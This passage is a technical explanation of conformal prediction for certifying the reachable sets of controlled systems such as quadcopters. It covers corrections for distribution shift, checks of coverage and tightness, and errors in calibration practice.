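Trajectory inflation suits a loop with a fixed controller and a known initial set, especially if the safety requirement may change, because the same flowpipe can be checked against any unsafe set. A value function is better for deciding where a system may start or when a backup controller must take over. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) calibrates this kind of switch with conformal prediction. If f is unknown but the controller is fixed, an engineer can fit J_π directly to simulations, as in the retraining step of Lin and Bansal. Christoffel sets are most useful when the state has few components and the reachable set has holes or separate pieces, which inflation could fill in or join.

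## Allowing for a deployed system that differs from the calibration data

The rank argument holds only if the new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the calibration set. A real drone may meet stronger gusts than the simulated one, run a later version of the controller, or take off from different places. Any of these differences can change the distribution of the scores, and the coverage guarantee for q then no longer holds.

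The loss of coverage can be severe. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) tests a network that estimates a spacecraft's orientation from images, with conformal regions calibrated on 1,000 synthetic images for 90% coverage. Coverage on other synthetic images was close to 90%. On real images, the regions for one version of the network contained the true orientation 9–13% of the time under a sun lamp and 21–27% of the time in a light box. Restoring 90% coverage under the sun lamp would require widening the error bound from about 0.5 to 2.8 radians, and the region would then include 78% of all possible orientations.

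A new controller can break the guarantee even if the physics stays the same. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example with the system ẋ = −(1 + x)u, which must keep x at or above 0. The surrogate predicts ẋ = u, which gets the sign of the command's effect wrong. During calibration the controller always applies u = −u₀, so x only grows and every run is safe. An engineer then takes the conformal bound r on the surrogate's error and builds a controller meant to be robust to errors up to r, which keeps u at or above r − γx, where γ is a positive constant. The surrogate predicts that this pushes x away from 0, but it actually pushes x towards 0, where the surrogate's error is 2r.

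With u₀ = γ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and a horizon of one second, r is 0.316. If the starting states are spread evenly over [0, 1], about 35% of them now end below 0.

A change in the initial states can also reduce coverage. A region with 99% coverage may miss every trajectory that starts in a corner of the initial set containing 1% of the calibration starts. In that case, a drone that always takes off from that corner will always leave the region.

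If the simulator is accurate and only the controller or the initial states change, the best remedy is to generate a new calibration set, which takes only minutes with a fast simulator. The methods below are for changes that the engineer cannot simulate or does not know in advance.

### A margin for total variation

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let τ be an upper bound on this distance between the distributions of calibration scores and deployment scores.

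"The score is at most q" is one such event, so its probability can fall by at most τ. If q has coverage 1 − ε + τ on the calibration distribution, it has coverage at least 1 − ε after the shift. The correction is therefore to run the usual procedure with ε − τ in place of ε. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the same bound for both the marginal and training-conditional guarantees.

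*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the general method, robust conformal prediction. It covers f-divergences, a family of distances that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The paper's theorem assumes a condition that total variation does not meet, but the argument above does not need that condition.

Hashemi and colleagues brought the method to flowpipes in 2024. Their formula, in the form Hashemi and colleagues gave it in 2025, takes the score with rank

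p = ⌈(L + 1)(1 + 1/L)(1 − ε + τ)⌉.

For 95% coverage, τ = 0.04 and L = 10,000, the product is 10,001 × 1.0001 × 0.99 = 9,901.98, so q is the 9,902nd smallest score. Without the shift it would be the 9,501st.

This formula seems to correct for the finite sample twice. Cauchois and colleagues apply the factor 1 + 1/L to a quantile of the L scores, which already replaces L with L + 1 in the rank, so the rank ⌈(L + 1)(1 − ε + τ)⌉ = 9,901 is enough. A difference of one rank in 10,000 hardly matters, but the extra factor raises the smallest usable calibration set in this example from 99 trajectories to 199.

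No finite threshold exists if τ is at least ε, because total variation measures how much probability moves but not how far. If τ = 0.05, the deployed drone may behave exactly as simulated on 95% of flights and do anything on the other 5%, so no finite bound is guaranteed to cover more than 95% of flights.

The distinction between scores and whole trajectories matters here, and τ refers to the scores. The 2024 theorem is stated for trajectories, and it is valid because computing a score from a trajectory cannot increase the distance. But a bound on the distance between trajectory distributions is usually too large to be useful. For example, a quadcopter flight of 100 steps contains 1,200 noise values. If their variance rises by 80%, anyone who knows the equations can tell almost every deployed flight from a simulated one, so the distance between the trajectory distributions is close to 1.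 In the experiment below, the distance between the score distributions was about 0.14.

### The cost in width

The correction moves q further into the tail of the scores. The table shows the bound on a single error for a target of 95%, with a large calibration set. The Student-t error has three degrees of freedom.

| Shift τ | Level used for calibration | Gaussian error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
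| 0 | 95% | 1.96 | 3.18 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 2.17 | 3.90 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 2.58 | 5.84 |
| 0.045 | 99.5% | 2.81 | 7.45 |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 3.29 | 12.92 |

A shift of τ = 0.04 widens the inflation by 31% for the Gaussian error and by 84% for the heavy-tailed one. As τ approaches ε, the width depends on fewer extreme scores, and the calibration set must grow. With η = 0.05, the training-conditional rule requires 59 trajectories without a shift and 299 with τ = 0.04.

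### Experiments with stronger noise

In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues calibrated at one noise level and tested at a higher one, twice for the quadcopter and once for the reversed Van der Pol oscillator. The rows marked "uncorrected" show results without a correction for this shift.

| | Quadcopter | Quadcopter, more noise | Van der Pol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the noise's standard deviation | 34% | 48% | 38% |
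| Assumed bound τ | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Estimated shift | 0.1445 | 0.2395 | 0.2085 |
| Target coverage | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| Level used for calibration | 95% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Score coverage, corrected | 88.58% | 80.50% | 95.87% |
| Score coverage, uncorrected | 70.86% | 49.64% | 55.73% |
| Set coverage, corrected | 100% | 100% | 95.91% |
| Set coverage, uncorrected | 100% | 100% | 56.52% |

Without the correction, the shift pushed score coverage below its target in all three cases, but it noticeably reduced the coverage of the region itself only for the oscillator. The quadcopter's uncorrected region still contained all 10,000 test trajectories because its surrogate flowpipe already had so much slack. The oscillator starts from a tiny square and its surrogate flowpipe is computed with the exact star method, which leaves almost no slack, so its set coverage is nearly the same as its score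 coverage.

The corrected coverage is well above the target everywhere. On the oscillator, the correction allowed for coverage to fall 22.5 percentage points from the 99.5% level, but it fell only 3.6. Stronger noise stretches all the scores, which separates the two score distributions most in the middle and much less in the tail, where the corrected threshold lies. The uncorrected threshold, at the 77% level, was close to the point of greatest separation, and its coverage fell about 21 points.

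The targets are also low. With shifts of 0.14 to 0.24, the method cannot promise 95%, or even 90%, for any of these systems.

In 2025, Hashemi and colleagues tested a smaller shift on the 27-dimensional powertrain with 4,000 time steps. The variance of the deployed noise was 20% higher than in calibration. They assumed τ = 0.04 was a valid bound, aimed for 95% coverage and used 10,000 calibration trajectories, which is the case worked out above. They plotted the region with deployed trajectories for eight of the 27 components but did not report the measured coverage.

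For comparison, a single Gaussian error whose variance rises by 20% shifts by 0.044, slightly more than their bound. Coverage at the 99% level would fall only to 98.1%, so setting τ slightly too low would probably cause no harm here.

### Where τ comes from

In the 2024 experiments, Hashemi and colleagues fixed τ first and then chose a noise level whose estimated shift was just below it. Estimating the shift took 300,000 trajectories. This is a fair way to test the theorem, but it doesn't help an engineer who has a simulator and a handful of real flights. Someone with 300,000 real flights could calibrate on them directly and would not need the correction.

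Cauchois and colleagues call choosing the shift a fundamental challenge and describe their method as heuristic. They search the existing data for large groups of inputs with poor coverage, and choose a shift large enough to restore coverage there. For a flowpipe, this could mean finding the tenth of the initial set with the worst predictions and raising q until 95% of the trajectories that start there are covered. This protects against a change in where flights start, but the search cannot detect the effect of a gust or a worn motor that appears in no calibration trajectory.

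An engineer who knows how the system has shifted can often set a better threshold than τ alone allows. Suppose the score is the size of one Gaussian error and the noise grows by 38%, as it does for the oscillator. The total variation distance is then 0.154, and a correction that uses only this distance gives no finite threshold for 95% coverage. An engineer who knows that the noise has grown by 38% can multiply the threshold by 1.38, from 1.96 to 2.70, which restores 95% coverage exactly.

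The Lévy–Prokhorov distance is a compromise that allows every score to grow by up to a fixed amount and a small share of the scores to change by any amount. In the same example, 99% of the errors grow by at most 0.97. Calibrating at 96% gives 2.05, and adding 0.97 gives a valid threshold of 3.03, which is larger than 2.70 but still finite.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to plan a robot's path among moving agents. It also reduces the shift before correcting for it, using a generative model that learns how the agents' movements depend on something observable, such as traffic density. During deployment, the model generates calibration data for the current density. The correction then only has to cover the difference between the generated and real movements, though that difference still needs a bound.

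If only the distribution of initial states changes, a bound on the ratio of the deployment density to the calibration density can help. Suppose the calibration starts are spread evenly over the quadcopter's initial set, and the real drone's starts are spread evenly over just one of 64 equal parts of that set. Any event is then at most 64 times as likely in deployment as in calibration, so calibrating at ε/64 is enough, which needs 1,279 trajectories at ε = 0.05. The total variation distance between the two distributions of starts is 63/64, which would be useless as a value for τ.

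### A score that hardly depends on the controller

The size of the shift also depends on the score. CDDR, the method of Huang and colleagues, uses a surrogate that takes the initial state and the commands the controller applied. The score is the surrogate's open-loop prediction error.

For a linear system sₖ₊₁ = a·sₖ + uₖ + wₖ, the commands then cancel if the surrogate has the right value of *a*. The true state and the prediction contain the same commands, so they differ only by accumulated noise. Changing the controller therefore changes the trajectory but not the prediction error. If the surrogate is slightly wrong, the controller affects the score only through the model error.

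Let ρ bound the scaled model error for every start in the initial set and every permitted command. The threshold q + 2ρ is valid for any controller that uses only those commands. One ρ allows for calibration trajectories in which the model error offset the noise, and the other for new trajectories in which it adds to the noise. Huang and colleagues have no way yet to estimate ρ from data. Their tests use q alone, so the coverage under other controllers is an experimental finding.

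They calibrated on random starts and random commands, then tested on the same distribution and on three others. In the first of these, every trajectory started at a corner of the initial set. The second replaced the random commands with a feedback controller. The third combined a corner start with the constant extreme command that drives the system furthest from its central path. The table gives coverage averaged over 20 calibration draws, with a target of 95%.

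| | Open-loop error: score coverage | Open-loop error: set coverage | Distance to the surrogate flowpipe: set coverage | Boxes around the states: set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 98.0% | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Corner starts | 97.7% | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 98.1% | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start, extreme command | 97.9% | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |
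| Volume at the last step | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.00062 | 0.00059 |

The last two columns calibrate on the states themselves. The boxes in the final column use no surrogate and surround the average state at each step. Under the extreme command, trajectories run along the edge of the surrogate flowpipe, where few calibration trajectories went, and coverage falls to 66.7% and 11.3%, respectively. The distance score's coverage is lower still with corner starts alone, at 62.1%. This is a drop of 36 percentage points, so the scores shift by at least 0.36 in total variation, far too much for any correction at ε = 0.05. The open-loop score's coverage never changes by more than 0.3 percentage points.

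This makes CDDR's region about six times as large in volume, or a little over 40% wider in each of the five components. The extra width is unnecessary when the controller is fixed and the starting states are known.

This protection holds only if the noise keeps its distribution, so CDDR alone would not have handled the 2024 experiments, although an engineer could add the margin for τ to its score. The commands also cancel exactly only in a linear system. In a nonlinear system, the physics may amplify noise more in some states than in others, so a controller that steers the system to different states can change the errors even if the surrogate is perfect. Huang and colleagues ran their nonlinear test without a controller, so it does not show how much this matters.

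### Why closed-loop surrogates do not gain this property

The surrogates of Hashemi and colleagues take only the initial state and return the trajectory of the whole loop, so they learn the controller's behaviour too. If the controller changes, the surrogate still predicts the trajectory under the old controller, and the difference becomes part of the prediction error.

Suppose the system is sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + uₖ + wₖ and the old controller applies uₖ = −0.2sₖ. A surrogate that models the old closed loop perfectly predicts that a state starting at 1 shrinks to 0.8⁶ = 0.26 after six steps. If the new controller applies uₖ = −0.1sₖ, the state is 0.9⁶ = 0.53 on average. The surrogate is off by 0.27 even though it was trained correctly, and more training data from the old loop would not reduce this error.

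Giving the surrogate the commands as an input removes this error but makes the flowpipe much larger, because it must allow for every permitted command. In the example, the starts lie in [−1, 1], the commands lie in [−0.2, 0.2], and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The table compares the width of the region after ten steps under the new controller, using error bounds that hold with 95% probability over all ten steps.

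| Method | Width after ten steps |
|---|---|
| New surrogate and calibration set for the new loop | 1.3 |
| One-step residual, with sets propagated through the new controller | 2.5 |
| Open-loop error, with every permitted command | 6.9 |

The open-loop region does not account for the controller steering the state back towards zero. The one-step residual also depends on the controller only through the model error, but the one-step method can account for this steering because it passes each set through the new controller before adding the next error box. Huang and colleagues found the one-step method looser than the open-loop method, but in their comparison both had to allow for every command. If the engineer knows the controller and it is stabilising, the one-step method can be tighter.

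Retraining on the new loop gives the tightest region and needs no assumption about model error, so it is the natural choice with a fast simulator. It is harder when data come from the real system, because the new controller has to run on that system before anyone has calibrated a region for it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by changing the controller in small steps. Before each step, they bound how far the change can move the trajectories and use that to bound how much the surrogate's error can grow. They add this second bound to the current threshold, run the new controller with the larger margin, and collect fresh calibration data for the next step.

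## Checking whether a finished region is valid and tight

A finished region may cover too few trajectories, or it may cover enough and still be too large to prove anything. Five checks, in this order, find the cause:

1. Count how many new trajectories have a score of at most q. A clear shortfall points to a programming error, reused data or a change in the distribution.
2. Count how many of the same trajectories lie in the region. A lower count than in step 1 means that the set computation has left something out. A much higher count means that the region has slack.
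3. Trace which trajectories determined which quantity. This finds selection effects that may be too small to show up in the counts.
4. Compare coverage between parts of the initial set. A good average can hide starts from which most trajectories leave the region.
5. Measure the region in the direction that matters for the safety requirement, and split its width by cause.

### Score coverage and set coverage

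Score coverage tests the calibration alone. It follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets. With 100 calibration trajectories and a target of 95%, a score coverage of 94% is unremarkable, but only about one calibration set in 200 gives 88% or less.

Lindemann and colleagues recommend repeating the calibration many times with new data to tell bad luck from a programming error. In their example of a robot navigating with noisy sensors, the target coverage is 95%. Over 500 repetitions with one test case each, coverage was 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000. The standard error is about one percentage point, so all three figures agree with the theory.

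They also plot a histogram of coverage across the repetitions, which should resemble the Beta distribution if the test set is much larger than the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration cases and their 500 test cases, two thirds of the histogram's variance comes from sampling the test cases.

Set coverage also depends on the surrogate flowpipe and the Minkowski sum. The table shows both kinds of coverage from Hashemi and colleagues' 2024 experiments. In the last two rows, the noise was stronger than during calibration, and the threshold was not corrected for the difference.

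| | Score coverage | Set coverage | Trajectories with a score above q that stay inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic system, triangle method | 95.05% | 96.31% | 25% |
| Quadcopter, triangle method | 99.99% | 100% | too few to tell |
| Van der Pol oscillator, exact method | 99.99% | 99.99% | too few to tell |
| Quadcopter, 48% more noise | 49.64% | 100% | all |
| Oscillator, 38% more noise | 55.73% | 56.52% | 2% |

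The quadcopter's set coverage was measured on 10,000 trajectories. At a miss rate of 0.01%, a sample of that size contains no misses 37% of the time, so the difference between 99.99% and 100% is not evidence of slack. The run with more noise does show slack, because half the trajectories had a score above q and every trajectory tested still stayed inside the set.

Part of a large gap like this comes from the Minkowski sum, which can cover a badly predicted trajectory because it falls close enough to the prediction from another initial state, as in the toy case. The rest comes from over-approximation in the surrogate flowpipe. More calibration trajectories will not close the gap, since calibration does not cause it. The oscillator has almost no slack of either kind.

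A simple way to measure slack is to count the test trajectories that lie in the surrogate flowpipe without inflation. If 95% already do, the inflation adds width that a 95% region does not need. The distance score described earlier would remove most of this extra width, but it would make the region more sensitive to changes in the controller or the starting states.

### How many test trajectories a claim needs

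If none of N new trajectories leaves the region, its miss probability is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For N = 10,000 this bound is 0.0003, three times the 0.0001 that a 99.99% region allows. The quadcopter's 100% observed coverage is therefore not enough to confirm 99.99% coverage. The table shows how many trajectories a test needs to confirm a given upper bound on the miss probability with 95% confidence.

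| Misses in the test | At most 5% | At most 1% | At most 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 63,000 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 170,000 |

A test of the minimum size usually fails unless the region's true miss probability is well below the limit ε. If the true miss probability is 2.5%, a test with 59 trajectories has only a 22% chance of confirming a 5% limit. A region that misses half as often as allowed needs about 21/ε trajectories for an 80% chance of passing, which is 420 trajectories at ε = 0.05 and 210,000 at ε = 0.0001.

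Reports should give the number of misses, because a rounded percentage can hide whether the test confirmed the coverage level. This is the case for the quadcopter's score coverage, where 20 or fewer scores above q among the 300,000 test trajectories would have confirmed 99.99%.

Measuring set coverage requires a membership test only for trajectories with a score above q, because the others lie in the region by construction. Of 300,000 quadcopter trajectories, about 30 need the test. Skipping the rest saves a lot of computation, since each test is a linear program, or up to 64 of them if the region is a union of 64 stars. Testing a few hundred low-scoring trajectories is still useful, because a single one outside the region proves that the set computation has a bug.

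### Faults in the use of data

The rank argument relies on the new trajectory being interchangeable with the calibration trajectories. Any choice that depends on the calibration scores breaks this symmetry, because it was made without the new trajectory's score.

Fitting the score on the calibration set can invalidate the coverage guarantee. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this in PCA-DDReach by drawing new trajectories for calibration. Suppose instead that each scale is set to the largest error in its component across a calibration set of 20,000 trajectories, with 1,200 error components per trajectory and ε = 0.0001. Every trajectory with the largest error in some component then scores exactly 1, and no trajectory scores higher. The threshold is therefore 1, and the box extends exactly to the largest calibration error in each component. A new trajectory exceeds that error in any given component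 with probability 1/20,001. If the errors are independent, it exceeds at least one of the 1,200 limits with probability 5.8%, which is 580 times ε. The probability is lower if the errors are correlated.

**Redrawing until the result is good enough.** Take L = 19 and ε = 0.05, so q is the largest of the 19 scores. Scale the scores so that a share x of all trajectories scores at most x. The coverage of q is then equal to q, and it averages 95%. Suppose the region stays clear of the ground only if q is at most 0.9. Then no region with 95% score coverage can pass.

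One calibration set gives q ≤ 0.9 with probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. An engineer who retrains the surrogate without improving it, draws a new calibration set each time and stops at the first success needs 7.4 attempts on average. Although each set was new, the engineer kept one that happened to contain no large errors, so the accepted region's average coverage is only 0.9 × 19/20 = 85.5%.

The training loop of Geng and colleagues carries this risk because it retrains when a conformal bound is high and verifies with the bounds from the last round. Retraining improves the controllers, so the loss is probably smaller than in the example, but the proofs do not account for it.

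**Choosing the surrogate with the lowest threshold reduces coverage.** If ten surrogates are equally accurate and their scores are independent, the lowest threshold gives an average coverage of 86% for L = 19 and 93.9% for L = 999, against a target of 95%. Scores from the same trajectories share noise, so the real loss is usually smaller. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) quotes Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound on the loss, which for ten models is 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 trajectories and 1.1 points with 20,000. A loss of that size is tolerable for some regions with 95% coverage, but the bound is useless at ε = 0.0001.

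Liang and colleagues also give a correction that needs no extra data. It keeps every model whose score of rank p − 1 is at most the winner's threshold, and takes the union of their prediction sets, all computed with that threshold. For surrogates with the same error scales, the result would be a union of inflated flowpipes. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) proposes another correction, which relies on a stable selection rule.

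*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) allows ε to be changed after seeing the region. It uses a confidence band for the whole distribution of scores, which is valid for every ε at once. With 10,000 trajectories and η = 0.05, the simplest such band lowers the guaranteed coverage by 1.4 percentage points.

Counting each time step as a separate sample overstates the amount of calibration data. One hundred trajectories of 50 steps contain 5,000 states, but the sample size L is 100. If an engineer calibrates a 95% threshold on single states, it covers 95% of states, not 95% of whole trajectories. When the errors at different steps are independent, only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of trajectories stay inside the region at every step. When the errors are strongly correlated, more trajectories stay inside, but the 5,000 scores carry little more information than 100 would. Counting states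 as samples in a test also overstates the sample size by a factor of 50.

To correct all these faults, the engineer settles the surrogate, the scales, the axes, ε and the rule for choosing q before drawing a final calibration set, then computes q once and reports the result whatever it is. In the redrawing example, average coverage returns to 95%, and the region fails the requirement 86% of the time. A test set also becomes selection data if a failed test leads to another attempt. To allow for this, an engineer who plans at most M attempts can test each at confidence 1 − η/M.

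### Starts with poor coverage

Lindemann and colleagues note that conformal prediction can't guarantee coverage for each individual start without further assumptions, but testing can reveal groups of starts with poor coverage. For the quadcopter, the 64 equal parts of the initial set can serve as these groups. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) advises using hundreds of test points per group to measure coverage to within about a percentage point. At 95% coverage, a standard error of one percentage point requires 475 trajectories per group, or 30,400 in total.

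Even if true coverage is 95% in every cell, the lowest measured coverage among the 64 cells will average less than 93%, purely by chance. With a simulator, the engineer can easily check whether the worst cell's coverage is really low by running new trajectories from that cell and estimating its coverage from those alone.

The best-known automatic search is worst-slab coverage. A slab is the set of starts for which a weighted sum of the components lies between two limits. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) tries 1,000 random directions and considers slabs that hold at least 20% of the data. It finds the slab with the lowest coverage on one half of the test set, then measures that slab's coverage on the other half. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) explains that using the same data for both steps biases the result.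 *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that the measure is too pessimistic when test data are scarce. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) allows slabs with as few as 30 test points, which gives a standard error of four percentage points at 95% coverage.

Slabs are too coarse to reveal poor coverage in a small corner. Suppose coverage is 96% everywhere except in a corner that holds 1% of the starts, where it is zero. A slab that holds 20% of the starts, including the whole corner, still has 91% coverage.

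A classifier can find more complicated patterns of uneven coverage. It learns to predict from a trajectory's initial state whether the trajectory stays inside the region, and if it beats a constant prediction on new data, coverage is uneven. *Colorful Pinball* describes a version that uses 1 − ε as the constant. For an inflated flowpipe, the measured average coverage is a better constant, because slack often raises coverage well above 1 − ε, and a classifier could then beat 1 − ε even if coverage were even. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) uses nearest neighbours to estimate how much coverage varies between inputs. This also needs only the initial states and whether each trajectory stayed inside.

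When misses are very rare, the simplest check is to look at where the missed trajectories start. If 30 of 300,000 trajectories leave the region and all 30 start in the same one of 64 equal cells, the miss rate in that cell is 0.64%, compared with 0.01% overall. More training data from that cell, or a separate threshold for it, would address the problem.

### Plots and measures of size

A two-dimensional plot can prove that a trajectory is outside the region but not that it is inside, so Hashemi and colleagues check membership with linear programming.

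Plots can also make a safe region look unsafe. In the toy case from the procedure section, the two intervals were [0.725, 1.675] and [0.52, 1.40]. Suppose a trajectory is unsafe if its first state is below 0.8 and its second is above 1.3. Both intervals contain unsafe values, but the hexagon does not touch the unsafe set. If the projections of the region and the unsafe set do not overlap in at least one plot, however, the region is certainly safe.

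The right measure of size depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Stay above the ground | Lowest altitude in the region over all steps |
| Keep two cars apart | Smallest difference between their positions |
| Limit the climb between two steps | Largest difference between the two altitudes |
| Avoid an obstacle | Smallest distance between the region and the obstacle |
| None yet | Widths divided by the range of simulated trajectories |

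For a star set, each of the first three measures can be computed by solving a linear program. Unlike a volume, these measures show how much margin remains.

Volume is also hard to compute in many dimensions. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* estimates it by drawing 50,000 random points from a bounding box and counting how many fall inside the region. In 12 dimensions, a ball fills 0.03% of its bounding cube, so about 16 of the points would land in it. In 20 dimensions, almost certainly none would.

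### Diagnosing a region that is too large

The diagnosis starts with the three contributions to the width, measured in the coordinate and at the step that matter. If most of the width is the true range of the surrogate's predictions, better calibration won't help. The engineer then has to restrict the initial set or improve the controller. Otherwise, these measurements show what to change first:

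| Measurement | Sign of trouble | Change first |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the surrogate flowpipe minus the range of predictions from random starts | Larger than the inflation | Set computation |
| Half-width qwⱼ divided by the 1 − ε quantile of the errors in component j | Very different between components | Score |
| Gap between F(s₀) and the average of 100 runs from s₀ | At least as large as the spread of the runs | Surrogate |
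| q divided by the 1 − ε quantile of a much larger sample of scores | Well above 1 | Sample size |

The larger samples in this table are for diagnosis only and must stay separate from the final calibration set.

When most of the region's size comes from the inflation, it is usually worth checking the score before the sample size. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, a poor score enlarged the region far more than a small calibration set did.

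Geng and colleagues build a similar diagnosis into their loop for parts of the initial set where simulations succeed but verification fails. If the conformal bound is too high, they split the part and retrain, as described earlier. If the bound is acceptable, they attribute the failure to over-approximation and train for a smaller Lipschitz constant, which in their experience nearly always tightens the sets.

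As an example, suppose the quadcopter's altitude interval at the last step is 1.96 wide at ε = 0.05. The surrogate flowpipe is 1.50 wide, and the inflation adds the other 0.46. Predictions from random starts range over 0.60, so the flowpipe has an excess width of 0.90. This excess is larger than the inflation, so the set computation is the first thing to improve. If the exact star method removes the excess, the interval's width falls to 1.06.

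Repeated runs from the same start show a noise level of 0.05 and a model error of 0.03, which combine to a standard deviation of 0.058. If the 600 errors are independent and Gaussian, the half-width of 0.23 equals the expected 3.93 standard deviations, so the scales are fine. Even a perfect surrogate would reduce the inflation only to 0.39. Scoring just the 50 altitude errors would reduce it to 0.38 without retraining.

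The finer set computation leaves the prediction errors unchanged, so the old threshold remains valid with an open-loop score.
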